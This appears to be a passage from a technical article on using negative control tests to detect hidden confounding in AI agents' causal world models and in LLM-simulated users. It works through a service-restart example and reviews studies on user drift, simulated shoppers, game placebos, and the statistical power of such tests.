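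Comparing averages checks only part of what the analysis assumes, as *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (2024) points out. If engineers restarted the service only in middling outages, and not in the mildest or the worst, the outages with and without a restart could both average 20 early errors but have very different distributions. The analyst can guard against this by comparing the control's whole distribution between the two groups. With a finished model, this requires generating a range of predictions instead of a single number.

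### Outcomes in systems the action cannot reach

A control can also come after the action, as long as the action can't affect it. *Selecting the most informative positive and negative controls for self-controlled case series* (Rudan, Katikireddi and colleagues, 2024) describes studies of COVID-19 vaccine safety that compared each person's hospital admissions before and after vaccination. Admissions could also have changed because hospitals had more free beds in one period than in the other. The researchers therefore counted admissions for hip fractures in older adults and for poisoning in children. A vaccine is unlikely to cause either, but a change in the number of free beds would affect both.

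For the restart agent, the control might be errors in another service that does not depend on the first one. A map of which programs call which others would support the assumption that the restart has zero effect on those errors. The shared bias structure would require that whatever makes an outage severe, such as a network fault, also causes errors in the other service. Meeting one requirement makes the other harder to meet. The restart almost certainly would not affect a service on separate machines in another country, but the network fault probably would not affect it either.

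*Split-door criterion* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2016) used a control of this kind to study Amazon's recommender system, whose actions are product suggestions. Each visit to a product's page exposes a shopper to a recommendation for another product. Shoppers who click on it might have visited that product anyway, because the same surge of interest may have drawn them to both. The study's control outcome was visits that reached the recommended product by other routes, such as a search. It assumed that any hidden demand that raises clicks on the recommendation also raises these direct visits. This assumption would fail if some source of demand brought shoppers to the product only through recommendations. The control also requires that the recommendation have no effect on direct visits, which would be false if shoppers noticed a recommendation and searched for the product later.

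Sharma and colleagues searched nine months of browsing records for pairs of products and periods in which visits to the first product's page were independent of direct visits to the second's, and measured the effect of recommendations only in those cases. They found more than 7,000 such cases, in which about 2.6% of visits led to a click that the recommendation had caused. Simple click-through rates ranged from 5% to 14% across product categories. They estimated that 50% to 80% of the traffic credited to recommendations would have occurred without them. A looser test for independence yielded over 20,000 cases, but about a fifth of those may have been confounded.

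### Actions with no route to the outcome

Agents often have actions that cannot affect the outcome of interest, and these can serve as negative control exposures. The "routine" label in the restart example would be a negative control exposure if the agent could attach it. Attaching the label cannot shorten the outage as long as the software hides it from everyone working on the outage. The shared bias arises because support staff attach the label mostly to minor outages. A sound model predicts a 40-minute outage whether or not the agent attaches the label, while a confounded model predicts a shorter outage when the agent attaches it.

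The reasons for taking the harmless action matter as much as its harmlessness. *Long-term neurologic outcomes of COVID-19* (Xu, Xie and Al-Aly, 2022) compared 605,453 US veterans who received an influenza vaccine on odd-numbered days with 571,291 who received it on even-numbered days. As expected, it found no significant difference in any of the neurological disorders studied. This is a useful check on the data processing and the statistics, but healthier people have no reason to prefer odd-numbered days, so the comparison could hardly have revealed a hidden difference in health. An agent's choice between two equivalent spellings of a command would be an equally weak control.

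### Future actions and past outcomes

A later action can also replace the real one in the test. Hunter and colleagues note that in studies of air pollution and deaths, pollution on the day after the deaths can serve as a negative control exposure. The discount agent's developers could similarly check whether next week's discount appears to raise this week's sales. Because a later discount cannot raise earlier sales, an apparent effect would suggest that some lasting factor, such as rising demand, influences both.

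The test can detect a hidden factor only if that factor persists from one decision to the next. If the severity of one outage is unrelated to that of the next, then whether engineers restart the service next time will be unrelated to the length of the present outage, and the test will pass however confounded the logs are. The test can also fail without a hidden confounder when decisions respond to results. For example, a manager who offers a discount because sales were poor creates a link between this week's sales and next week's discount. This week's discount may also influence both this week's sales and next week's discount, so the analyst should hold it fixed.

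Rudan and colleagues mention a related check, which compares two periods that both precede a new policy. A company that credits its agent with shortening outages could repeat the calculation as if it had deployed the agent three months earlier, using only records from before the actual deployment. If outages also seem to have become shorter after the earlier date, something else was already shortening them.

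### Actions issued but blocked

Sometimes an agent or a person issues a command that the system does not carry out. Such episodes form a placebo population, which Ye and colleagues call a placebo sample. In these episodes, the reasons for issuing the command are present without its effect. Suppose a lock rejects every restart command for a month, and engineers learn of this only after each outage has ended. At the company where severity guides engineers' decisions, outages with a rejected command will still average 28 minutes and the others 52. The command cannot have caused this difference, because the execution log shows that no restart took place. At the company where engineers toss a coin and restarts really work, both groups will average 52 minutes.

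The test requires that issuing the blocked command not affect the outage in any other way. For example, engineers who notice the rejection might switch to a different repair, which could change how long the outage lasts. The lock should also apply to all outages. If it rejected commands only in the worst ones, that selection would itself create a difference in duration. Blocked commands seem especially suited to agents because agents' permission systems record each refusal, but using them as negative controls is still only a proposal.

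### Keeping the control out of the inputs

Testing a variable that the model already takes as an input cannot reveal confounding. Suppose that the early error count is low in 80% of minor outages and high in 80% of severe ones, and that the agent's model takes this count as an input. Low-count outages last 22 minutes on average with a restart and 40 without one. High-count outages last 40 and 58 minutes. The model still predicts a false saving of about 18 minutes, compared with 24 when it ignored the error count. A test that uses the error count will pass anyway, because the model compares only outages with the same count level. A variable that the model does not use, such as customer complaints before the decision, could still reveal the problem.

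*The State of Applied Econometrics* gives a formal version of this rule. The analyst divides the recorded variables into one that serves as the control, Xᵖ, and the remainder, Xʳ. With W for the action, the test is whether:

W ⊥ Xᵖ | Xʳ

This means that the action is independent of the control among cases with the same values of the remaining variables. The result is relevant to the main analysis only if those remaining variables would be enough to remove the confounding. If the logs recorded severity and the model used it, the model's predictions would be correct. Removing severity from the inputs and using it as the control would then make the test fail, but the failure would not be evidence against the model.

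The lottery study had six years of earlier earnings, so the researchers could hold out one year and still adjust for the other five. The same test gave a different result on data that the economist Robert LaLonde used in 1986 to evaluate a job training programme. With 1975 earnings as the negative control, only one earlier year remained for adjustment, and trainees still differed significantly from the comparison group (p = 0.006).

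Withholding a variable from a model is harder when the model reads a lot of text. A language model that receives the total number of errors and the number after the decision can subtract to get the number before it. Lin and colleagues chose their controls only from traits that their prompts had left unspecified. They warn that controls only weakly related to the hidden traits can make the bias look smaller than it is.

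### What developers can do that epidemiologists cannot

Developers can log every input to an agent, including its memory and any random numbers it uses, whereas doctors cannot list everything that influenced a decision to vaccinate. If nothing else influences the agent's choice, every back-door path passes through a logged input, so adjusting for the inputs removes the confounding, provided the agent sometimes tries each action in each situation. Developers can also randomise some of the actions, which makes adjustment unnecessary. A negative control test on such records mainly checks whether the logging and randomisation worked. It might show, for example, that people had been overriding the agent for unrecorded reasons.

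None of this removes the confounding from records that the agent inherited. Suppose the agent decides at random whether to restart in each of 1,000 new outages, and the developers add these records to the engineers' 1,000. In the combined logs, outages with a restart average 34 minutes and the others 46, so half of the false saving remains. The early error counts average 17 and 23 in the combined logs, but 20 for both groups in the agent's own records. Running the test separately on each source would therefore show where the confounding came from. This may be impossible for a language model, because its training text mixes the decisions of countless people whose reasons no one can now recover.

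Simulators also let researchers rewind an episode, change one thing and run it again. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) describes this method. One agent in the paper had learned to collect a reward in a maze where the floor type always matched the side that held the reward. It chose the left side 99.6% of the time when the reward was there. When the researchers set the reward's location independently of the floor, that figure fell to 53.6%, because the agent had been following the floor. A second agent, trained on all combinations of floor and location, stayed at 99.6%.

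That experiment examined the causes of an agent's choices, not the agent's predictions about their effects. But the same access would let developers check a proposed control by running each simulated outage with and without a restart and seeing whether the control variable changes. Epidemiologists, by contrast, usually have to infer from background knowledge that the effect is zero.

### Finding controls systematically

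Bots and colleagues describe three ways to compile candidates in drug research. Researchers can apply written criteria by hand, use a program such as LAERTES to screen labels and publications, or reuse controls from similar studies. The criteria for a drug include no mention of the outcome on its label, no association found in trials and large studies, and no convincing case reports. With each method, researchers still have to check every candidate for a shared bias structure. For an agent, the corresponding evidence would be documentation, maps of dependencies between programs, past incident reports and trials on a test system.

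Longer lists of negative controls often have weaker evidence behind each control. *Objective study validity diagnostics* describes an evaluation of blood pressure drugs that used 11,716 negative controls, each a combination of two drugs and an outcome. The only requirement was that the outcome not appear on the label of either drug or of any other drug in the same class. An earlier list also required that there be no evidence of a link in publications or in spontaneous reports of side effects, so its controls were more likely to be truly negative. *Real-world performance of large-scale propensity score adjustment strategies* used 160 control outcomes selected by a combination of automated algorithms and manual review.

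Lists of negative controls also go out of date. *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators*, which used 58 negative controls, notes that choosing them is difficult because knowledge of what drugs cause keeps changing. In software, the causal relationships themselves change. An update that makes one service depend on another can invalidate a control.

Another approach searches the data for variables that behave like controls. Kummerfeld, Lim and Shi (2022), in *Data-driven Automated Negative Control Estimation (DANCE)*, test candidates in groups of three. Suppose that a hidden factor U with a variance of 1 influences the candidates X, Y and Z with strengths a, b and c, and the action T with strength d. If all relationships are linear and nothing else connects these variables, the covariance of any two is the product of their strengths. It follows that:

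cov(X, Z) × cov(Y, T) = cov(X, T) × cov(Y, Z) = abcd

If X also influenced Z directly, the two products would no longer match. DANCE accepts a group of three if the data are consistent with six such equations, three involving the action and three involving the outcome. In simulations with at least 300 records, this test separated valid groups from invalid ones almost perfectly. In the harder simulation, only 12 of the 35 possible groups were valid. With 1,000 records, effect estimates that used randomly chosen candidates had an average error of about 14%, while those that used DANCE's selection were within 1%.

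The proof assumes a single hidden confounder, although that may be a combination of several factors. It also assumes that the action does not affect any of the candidates, which is what an analyst most needs to know. Three variables that depend only on the action would satisfy all six equations, because the action would take the place of the hidden confounder. For an agent, it would therefore be safer to apply DANCE only to variables that the action is already known not to affect, because of time order or the system's design.

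Kummerfeld and colleagues also tried the method on 72 recorded characteristics of 5,735 critically ill patients, some of whom had a heart catheter procedure. It accepted 43 groups, and the pair it selected most often was a history of dementia, stroke or Parkinson's disease and a history of bleeding in the upper digestive tract. Doctors might well consider dementia before an invasive procedure, so a medical expert should still review the selection. *Automating the Selection of Proxy Variables of Unmeasured Confounders* (2024) extends data-driven search to cases with several treatments and several hidden confounders, and allows candidates that affect the outcome.

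## What have negative controls revealed about language models so far?

The fullest negative control study of an AI system is by Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Carnegie Mellon University, who in May 2026 tested language models that simulate human users. The simulated users' race, politics and other fixed traits depended on their experimental condition. The study tests a model of how users respond to an agent rather than the model an agent uses to plan its own actions, but an agent that has to predict its user's reactions needs much the same kind of model.

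### Experiments on simulated users

Developers can use simulated users to compare two versions of an agent without recruiting people. They prompt a language model to play a person, such as a 30-year-old man. One copy talks to the old version and another to the new one, and each then reports how satisfied it is. This looks like a randomized trial, and the same person even seems to receive both versions.

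When a language model simulates a user, the prompt fixes only a few of the user's traits, and the model infers the rest from the whole conversation. Lin and colleagues give the example of two health coaching agents, one that discusses exercise in technical terms and one that speaks more generally. The model may answer the first as a serious athlete would and the second as someone less active. If the simulated user is more satisfied with the second agent, that agent may be better, or less active people may be easier to please.

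Lin and colleagues call this user drift. A real man's fitness is fixed before the coach speaks, but the model infers it from what the coach says. That inference is sensible in ordinary text, because athletes do seek out technical coaches, but it is wrong in an experiment, where the researcher chooses the coach. The sequence models that treat their own actions as evidence make a related mistake.

Let A be the version of the agent, L the traits fixed by the prompt, X all of the person's traits and Y the response. The simulation produces:

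E[Y | A = a, L] = Σ E[Y | A = a, X, L] P(X | A = a, L)

The sum is over the possible values of X. In a randomized trial, the weights would be P(X | L), which do not depend on A. The comparison based on the restart logs had the same problem, because it weighted minor and severe outages differently in the two groups.

### How drift distorts an effect

Write μ(a, b) for the average response to agent a among the kind of people who appear in conversations with agent b. The observed effect is μ(1, 1) − μ(0, 0), which changes the agent and the people at once. The bias comes from changing only the people, and Lin and colleagues average it over the two agents:

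bias = ½ [μ(1, 1) − μ(1, 0)] + ½ [μ(0, 1) − μ(0, 0)]

true effect = observed effect − bias

The true effect here is for a population drawn equally from the two groups. As an invented example, suppose that people rate the two coaches out of 10 as follows:

| | Athletes | Less active people |
|---|---|---|
| Technical coach | 6 | 8 |
| General coach | 5 | 7 |

Athletes rate the technical coach 6 and the general coach 5, while other users rate them 8 and 7, so everyone rates the technical coach one point higher. But suppose that 80% of the simulated users become athletes when they talk to the technical coach, and only 20% when they talk to the general one. The technical coach then averages 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 8 = 6.4 and the general coach averages 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 7 = 6.6, so the technical coach appears to be 0.2 points worse. With either coach, raising the share of athletes from 20% to 80% lowers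 the average rating by 1.2. The bias is therefore −1.2, and the true effect is −0.2 + 1.2 = 1.

Nobody can do this calculation for a real simulation, because the inferred traits are hidden. But the experimenters can ask the simulated user about a trait the agent could not have changed.

### Total variation distance

To compare the answers in the two conditions, Lin and colleagues use the total variation distance. With Z for the negative control outcome, it is:

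TVD = ½ Σ | P(Z | A = 1, L) − P(Z | A = 0, L) |

The distance is 0 if the answers have the same distribution in both conditions and 1 if they do not overlap at all. Suppose that a persona answers a question about political party as follows:

| | Republican | Democrat | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Condition 0 | 30% | 45% | 25% |

The differences are 20, 15 and 5 points, so the distance is half of 0.40, or 0.20. This means a fifth of the people in one group would have to change party for the groups to match.

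Lin and colleagues note that the measured distance will exceed zero by chance even without drift. For a trait with two equally likely values, the observed shares in the two conditions will differ by about 0.10 on average with 30 trials per condition, and by about 0.25 with five. Averaging over many personas does not remove this effect, because distances are never negative and so chance differences cannot cancel out. Analysts should therefore compare the measured distance with the distance expected by chance, which they can estimate by shuffling the condition labels among the trials.

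### The experiments

Lin and colleagues wrote the ages and sexes of real survey respondents, book raters and film raters into prompts, then ran two kinds of experiment.

| | Opinion survey | Book and film recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Two conditions | A statement stressing border security, or one stressing what immigrants contribute | An agent that discusses a title favourably, or one that discusses it unfavourably |
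| Main outcome | Whether reducing illegal immigration is a high or low priority | How likely the user is to read or watch the title, from 1 to 4 |
| Negative controls | Citizenship, race, party, ideology, and the priority of five other issues | Citizenship, race, party, ideology, and whether the user had already heard of the title |

Six models played the users. Five were open models with 4 to 31 billion parameters: Gemma-3-4B, GPT-OSS-20B, two versions of Qwen3-30B, and Gemma-4-31B. Each simulated 100 personas, with 30 trials per persona in each condition. The sixth, Gemini 3 Flash, was limited to 10 personas and 5 trials because of the computation it required.

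They also tried to reduce the drift. After each round, they asked the simulated users about two more traits and picked one trial's answers at random from the two conditions. They added these answers to the persona's prompt in both conditions and started new conversations. They asked first about generic traits (region, income, education, marital status, religion and attendance at religious services), then asked 20 questions written for the topic, such as whether the person's industry employs many immigrants or how many books the person reads in a year.

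### What they found

Before any traits were added, the negative controls differed substantially between conditions in most cases. In the survey, most models drifted by similar amounts, but the smallest, Gemma-3-4B, drifted much more. In the book and film conversations, drift varied widely between models. GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-4B drifted very little when discussing films.

In the survey, the distance eventually fell as the prompts became more detailed. But for several models, including Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3, it rose at first, as the prompts added region, income, education and marital status. Adding religion generally lowered it, and adding the questions about the topic lowered it further. This matters because researchers usually describe simulated people by generic traits such as region and income. The same problem occurs in observational studies, where adjusting for some confounders but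 not others can increase the bias.

The results for recommendations were more mixed. The distance fell clearly for Gemma-4-31B with both books and films, for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma-3-4B with books, and for both versions of Qwen3 with films. It hardly changed for GPT-OSS-20B.

The estimated effect on the main outcome also shifted during the first few rounds and then levelled off. If the two groups had contained the same kinds of people from the start, adding traits should have made little difference, so the shift is some evidence that drift had biased the original estimates. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception in the survey, where its estimated effect began and settled near zero, probably because Google trains the model to stay neutral on sensitive topics.

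Part of the fall in the distance could be a by-product of the method, because a persona with a long description may give the same answer in nearly every trial, which also reduces chance differences. If a two-valued trait goes from a 50/50 split to a 95/5 split, the distance expected by chance with 30 trials drops from 0.10 to about 0.04. The early rise is harder to explain this way.

Lin and colleagues suggest that models that are better at inference drift more because they can better work out what kind of person would be having the conversation. In a separate check with books, Gemma-4-31B was the best at repeating its assigned traits after the conversation. The worst were GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-4B, the two that barely drifted with films. But Gemma-3-4B drifted the most in the survey, so six models are not enough to establish the pattern.

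### Problems with the controls

Some of the controls were too insensitive. With books, for example, some models' demographic answers barely changed between conditions, even though the estimated effect on the main outcome kept changing as traits were added. A user's race may have little to do with whether the model imagines a keen or reluctant reader.

The intervention itself may have affected other controls. One of the survey statements mentions national security, and reading it could change how a real person answers the control question about the priority of dealing with terrorism. To a lesser extent, a long conversation about a book could change whether someone reports having heard of it. A difference on these controls could therefore be a real effect rather than drift.

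Refusals can also distort the distance. The researchers counted any answer outside the listed options as "unknown", and GPT-OSS-20B often refused to answer in the film conversations. If nearly every answer is "unknown" in both conditions, the distance will be close to zero however much the imagined user has changed, so the model's apparent stability with films may be partly due to refusals. If refusal rates differ between conditions, the distance could rise even when the traits have not changed.

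The study tested whether the two simulated groups were comparable. It did not test whether they resembled real users, or compare its adjusted effects with those from an experiment on people. Adding traits can make the groups match each other while moving both away from the population of interest, and some models' overall mix of answers did shift from round to round.

### Prices and simulated shoppers

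Gui and Toubia (2023) included a human benchmark in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*. They asked GPT-4o-mini to act as a customer in a grocery shop, and varied the prices of 40 products from zero to twice the regular price. They also asked it to fill in details missing from the prompt. When the stated price was higher, the model gave a higher price for the customer's last purchase, a higher price for a competing product and a later expiry date. The price of the last purchase is a clear negative control outcome, since today's price cannot change what someone paid before.

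They then asked whether the customer would buy the product. In a survey of 991 Americans, purchases fell steadily as the price rose. The simulated customers bought more as the price rose from a low level, then less as it rose further. This remained true without the price of zero, which might have confused a model. The negative controls suggest this may have happened because a very low price led the model to imagine food that was about to expire.

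Gui and Toubia trace the error to an ambiguous prompt. "The product is priced at $5" could mean that an experimenter set the price, which calls for P(Y | do(A)), or that the shop happened to charge it, which calls for P(Y | A). The two questions have different answers, so no model can answer both correctly from the same wording.

Telling the model that the price had been drawn at random reduced the average error in predicted purchase rates for every GPT model tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o-mini, the error fell from 0.53 to 0.40. Fine-tuning on the survey data lowered it to 0.13, and also revealing the randomization in both training and testing lowered it to 0.11. The improvement from the prompt fits the confounding explanation, but the new prompt also told the model to act as an expert in predicting customers instead of as a customer, which could account for some of the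 gain.

Gui and Toubia also tried specifying more about the customer, as Lin and colleagues later did. With 14 demographic traits, the average error was 0.23. Adding a score for how readily the person spends money cut it to 0.10, but adding ten more traits raised it to 0.20. Gui and Toubia think the model gives too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions. When they specified a competitor's price for Coca-Cola, simulated customers, unlike real shoppers, always bought the Coke if it cost no more than the competitor and never when it cost more. A longer description could therefore reduce the drift that Lin and colleagues measure and still make the predicted effect less accurate.

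*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) found that how closely LLM-simulated responses resemble human ones is only weakly related to how accurate the estimated treatment effects are, and that making the responses more realistic can make the estimates less accurate. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) adds that checks on past data can show that simulated responses are a poor substitute for human ones, but can't confirm that they are a good substitute for a new treatment.

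### Placebo changes in a strategy game

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing an agent's own causal world model. Their benchmark, *CivWorldBench*, uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations trade, expand and fight. The researchers saved a game, made a change and let the game continue. They also made a matched placebo change that should have had little or no effect, such as raising a ruler's aggression by 3 points instead of 90. Language models read a description of each change and predicted the results.

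Most of the models predicted almost as large an effect from the placebo as from the real change. The table gives the average size of the predicted effect for four of the eleven models, scaled so that different quantities can be compared.

| | Real change | Placebo change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.38 | 0.30 |

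GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when it had software tools, a manual of the game's rules, and time to work through each case. Its response to placebos was then about a seventh of its response to real changes.

The placebos were imperfect because some, such as destroying a small city instead of a large one, do have small effects. In 56% of the comparisons, the placebo changed nothing in the game. In the rest, many of the differences may be due to chance, since any edit can change which random numbers the game draws.

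Hidden confounding is probably not the cause of these failures. The prompt describes each change as an outside edit, so the model has no player's motives to draw inferences from. Li and colleagues conclude that the models overreact to being told that something has changed. The models are also predicting the results of the researchers' edits, not of moves the models might make.

### World models trained on recorded actions

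*Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026) discusses confounding in a common test of whether a world model has learned what actions do. Developers shuffle the recorded actions or replace them with zeros. If the model's predictions get worse, the developers conclude that the actions matter.

The restart example shows why this fails. Restarts do not affect duration, but shuffling them among the outages would still raise the confounded model's mean squared error from 256 to 544, because it would destroy the information they carry about severity.

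The paper tested such checks on simulated systems in which the actions had no effect. With 512 units, the checks indicated an effect in all 256 runs for every model. In an image-based simulation where the recorded actions depended on something the model could not observe, they indicated an effect in 64% to 100% of test episodes. These simulations amount to a negative control test of the checks themselves. As a remedy, the paper proposes a randomization test that uses the world model's score as its statistic. The work concerns world models trained on experimental and simulated data, not language models.

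*Feedback-Robust AI for Patient Knowledge Graphs* (Syed, 2026) tested twelve methods for learning causal relations from the records of 3,442 operations. Anaesthetists adjust drugs and ventilation in response to the patient's condition, as an agent adjusts its actions to its surroundings. As a negative control exposure, Syed replaced each patient's recorded sequence of actions with another patient's, which could not have affected them. Two of the methods still found about 18 of 29 relations significant, when about 1.5 would be expected by chance.

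Syed then used the false effects to calibrate the methods, but some methods still got the direction of an effect wrong. A faster ventilator lowers the carbon dioxide in a patient's breath, but anaesthetists speed up the ventilator when carbon dioxide is high. The two can therefore rise together, and some methods concluded that a faster ventilator raises carbon dioxide. The borrowed actions could not reveal this error because nobody had chosen them in response to the patient who received them.

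### Other tests that share the name

*DoAtlas-1* (2026), a system that compiles medical evidence for clinical AI, uses negative controls much as epidemiologists do. It runs its analysis on pairs of exposures and outcomes that should be unrelated and counts how many appear significant. This measures how often the analysis produces false positives, but doesn't test whether any language model understands cause and effect.

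Three other papers use the logic of negative controls, but none estimates the effect of an action. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) tests whether an algorithm predicts its intended target better than it predicts something it should not be measuring. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) attached irrelevant labels to answers that language models were judging, and found that the labels swayed most of the models. *CleanScore* (2026) looks for signs that a model was trained on a benchmark's questions, and compares it with models trained on unrelated or merely similar material.

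Some benchmarks use "negative control" only as a name for a type of question. *VERITAS* (2026), an AI system that tests hypotheses about medical images, was scored on 12 "negative controls", hypotheses it should reject. A wrong answer to one of these is an ordinary mistake, not a sign that a hidden confounder has distorted some other result.

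## How much does a passed or failed test tell us?

A negative control test can fail when the main analysis is sound, or pass when the analysis is badly confounded. How much a result tells us depends on how likely each of these mistakes is. The false alarm rate, p₀, is the probability that the test fails when the main analysis is sound. The power, p₁, is the probability that the test fails when the analysis has the suspected fault.

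### From a result to the odds

Eggers and colleagues combine the two probabilities using Bayes' rule. Let H₀ be the hypothesis that the main analysis is sound, and H₁ the hypothesis that it has one particular fault, such as confounding by severity. After x failures in n tests, the probability of each hypothesis is:

P(H₀ | x) = P(x | H₀) P(H₀) / P(x)

P(H₁ | x) = P(x | H₁) P(H₁) / P(x)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(x). The left side becomes the posterior odds, the odds that the analysis is sound given the results. The right side includes the prior odds, P(H₀) / P(H₁).

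Suppose that all the tests have the same p₀ and p₁, and that under either hypothesis their results are independent. Any particular sequence of x failures and n − x passes then has probability p₀ˣ(1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ˣ if the analysis is sound, and p₁ˣ(1 − p₁)ⁿ⁻ˣ if it is faulty. The number of possible sequences is the same in both cases and cancels, which leaves:

posterior odds = prior odds × [p₀ˣ (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ˣ] / [p₁ˣ (1 − p₁)ⁿ⁻ˣ]

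Passing a single test multiplies the odds that the analysis is sound by (1 − p₀) / (1 − p₁), and failing it multiplies them by p₀ / p₁. The table shows the results for a false alarm rate of 5%. The last two columns assume that the analysis was equally likely to be sound or faulty before the test.

| Power | A pass multiplies the odds by | A failure divides the odds by | Probability of being sound after a pass | Probability of being sound after a failure |
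|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 | 19 | 95% | 5% |
| 80% | 4.75 | 16 | 83% | 6% |
| 15% | 1.12 | 3 | 53% | 25% |
| 5% | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, power equals the false alarm rate, so the test is uninformative. This happens when the restart agent's developers use the day of the week as a control. Severity does not influence the day, so the test fails 5% of the time whether or not severity confounds the logs. A pass favours the analysis, and a failure counts against it, only if p₁ is greater than p₀.

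A control that is informative in one study can be worthless in another. Hip fractures could reveal the effect of changing hospital capacity in the COVID-19 vaccine studies because those studies compared each person's admissions at different times. In *Negative controls for bias detection within exposure-anchored self-controlled designs*, Trang, Bazelier and colleagues (2026) point out that hip fractures would not have revealed this effect in a study that compared vaccinated and unvaccinated people on the same dates. Both groups would have been at the same stage of the pandemic.

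The prior odds matter too. Eggers and colleagues give the example of an experiment in which a coin toss decides who gets the treatment. The two groups might differ in a way that a weighted coin would explain better than a fair one, but weighting a coin seems to be physically impossible, so one should still believe the coin was fair. Similarly, suppose the odds are 99 to 1 that engineers at the coin-tossing company follow the coin. A failed test with 80% power would reduce those odds to about 6 to 1, which still leaves an 86% probability that the analysis is sound.

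Eggers and colleagues offer the formula mainly as a guide to thinking, because analysts rarely know p₁. Even p₀ can be higher than the nominal 5% if the control has a bias of its own. In the Ukrainian study, people with satellite television may have been richer and more mobile than other viewers, and this could have confounded the test without affecting the main analysis. If that raised the false alarm rate to 20%, failing a test with 80% power would divide the odds by 4 instead of 16.

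The formula also treats all failed tests alike. With 500 restarted outages and 500 others, a difference of 12 early errors might be more than twelve times its standard error. Chance would almost never produce such a difference, so it is much stronger evidence than one that barely reaches significance.

### What determines power

Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared over D-Squared*, suggested a rule for the number of cases that a comparison of two averages needs in each group:

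n = 16 s² / d²

Here s is the standard deviation within each group and d is the true difference between the averages. The rule gives 80% power with a false alarm rate of 5%.

The standard error of the difference is √(2s²/n), and the test fails when the observed difference is more than about 2 standard errors from zero. For the test to fail 80% of the time, the true difference, d, has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. So d = 2.84√(2s²/n). Squaring both sides and solving for n gives about 16 s²/d².

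Suppose early error counts have a standard deviation of 15 in each group. The averages with and without a restart differ by 12 errors, so n = 16 × 225 / 144 = 25. With only 25 outages in each group, the developers would have an 80% chance of detecting the confounding.

Now suppose severity barely affects early errors, so minor outages average 19 and severe ones 21. If the engineers' decisions do not change, the restarted outages average 19.4 early errors and the others 20.6, a difference of 1.2. The test now needs 16 × 225 / 1.44 = 2,500 outages in each group. Yet the bias in the main effect is still 24 minutes, because severity affects durations and restarts as much as before.

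With the 1,000 outages in the logs, the original control is almost certain to reveal the problem. The weaker control has a power of only about 24% to detect a false saving of 24 minutes. With 270 outages in each group, its power would be about 15%, as in the third row of the table.

Halving the standard deviation of the noise cuts the number of cases needed to a quarter, just as doubling the difference does. An analyst can reduce the noise by adjusting for variables that predict the control but are unrelated to the confounder, such as how much traffic the service usually handles.

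Bots and colleagues warn that rare events make weak controls. For a yes-or-no control, Lehr replaces s² with p(1 − p), where p is the average of the two groups' proportions. If an alarm went off before the decision in 1% of restarted outages and 2% of the others, the test would need about 2,400 outages in each group. A test of the "routine" label, which appears on 74% of restarted outages and 26% of the others, would need only 17 per group.

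Analysts can make a pass more convincing by raising the test's power. Raising it from 80% to 95% changes the 16 in Lehr's rule to 26, so the original control would need 41 outages in each group instead of 25. A pass would then multiply the odds by 19 instead of 4.75. Lowering the false alarm rate to 1% while keeping 80% power requires almost as many outages, but it mainly makes failures more convincing. A pass would still multiply the odds by only 4.95.

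Developers who test a finished model rather than the logs can collect more answers without waiting for more outages. But each answer takes computation, so these tests can lack power too. In their study of simulated users, Lin and colleagues ran 30 trials per persona in each condition for most models. By Lehr's rule, 30 trials give 80% power for a single persona only if the share of trials giving one of two answers shifts by at least about 37 percentage points. Pooling 100 personas would reduce this to about 4 points, but only if they all drifted in the same direction. Collecting more answers also can't make a weak control respond more strongly to the confounder.

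### Why a pass is not proof of no bias

Suppose the developers use the weaker control on their 1,000 outages and happen to observe the true difference of 1.2 errors. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.7 to 3.1, which includes zero, so the test passes. But the interval also includes 1.2, the difference a 24-minute bias would produce, and 1.2 fits the data better than zero does.

Penning de Vries and Groenwold add that high power to detect a small association with the control is not the same as high power to detect a small bias in the main effect. With the original control, a difference of one early error corresponds to 2 minutes of bias, because severe outages have 20 more early errors and last 40 minutes longer. With the weaker control, the same difference corresponds to 20 minutes. Whether a difference is small therefore depends on the control.

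A very large sample, by contrast, can make a test fail even when the bias is small. With 50,000 outages in each group, a difference of 0.3 errors on the original control would be clearly significant, but the bias in the main effect would be only about half a minute. *An Equivalence Approach to Balance and Placebo Tests* (Hartman and Hidalgo, 2018) describes a real case, in which Brady and McNulty used records of millions of voters to study how moving polling places in Los Angeles affected turnout. Most differences between their groups were statistically significant simply because the sample was so large, so they discussed the size of the differences instead.

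One defence of the usual tests is that a small sample also makes it harder to find a significant main effect, so a researcher gains little from having few cases. Hartman and Hidalgo reply that this defence doesn't help when the main claim is that an effect is negligible, for example that restarts do no harm. The defence can also fail when the main effect is large. By Lehr's rule, the developers need only about seven outages in each group to detect the false saving of 24 minutes with 80% power (a slight underestimate for such a small sample), but 2,500 for the weaker control. Over a wide range of sample sizes, they would probably find a significant benefit from restarting and then pass the test.

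In a 2018 blog post, the statistician Andrew Gelman criticized researchers who conclude that their model is fine because the main effect is significant and the placebo effect is not. The two estimates may not differ significantly from each other. A reader replied with an example in which the main estimate is 2.5 and the placebo estimate is 0.5, each with a standard error of 1. The difference of 2 is only 1.4 times its standard error, but the reader would still find the main result more credible after seeing the placebo result.

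The reader is right if the two analyses would share the same bias. If the whole 2.5 were bias and the placebo analysis had the same bias, the test would have failed about 71% of the time, so a pass multiplies the odds against that bias by about 3.2. If the placebo analysis had only a fifth of the bias, the test would have failed about 8% of the time, so a pass is almost no evidence against bias. Dreber, Johannesson and Yang (2023), in *Selective Reporting of Placebo Tests in Top Economics Journals*, suggest a stricter standard: the placebo estimate should differ significantly from the main estimate but not from zero. The reader's example would not meet this standard.

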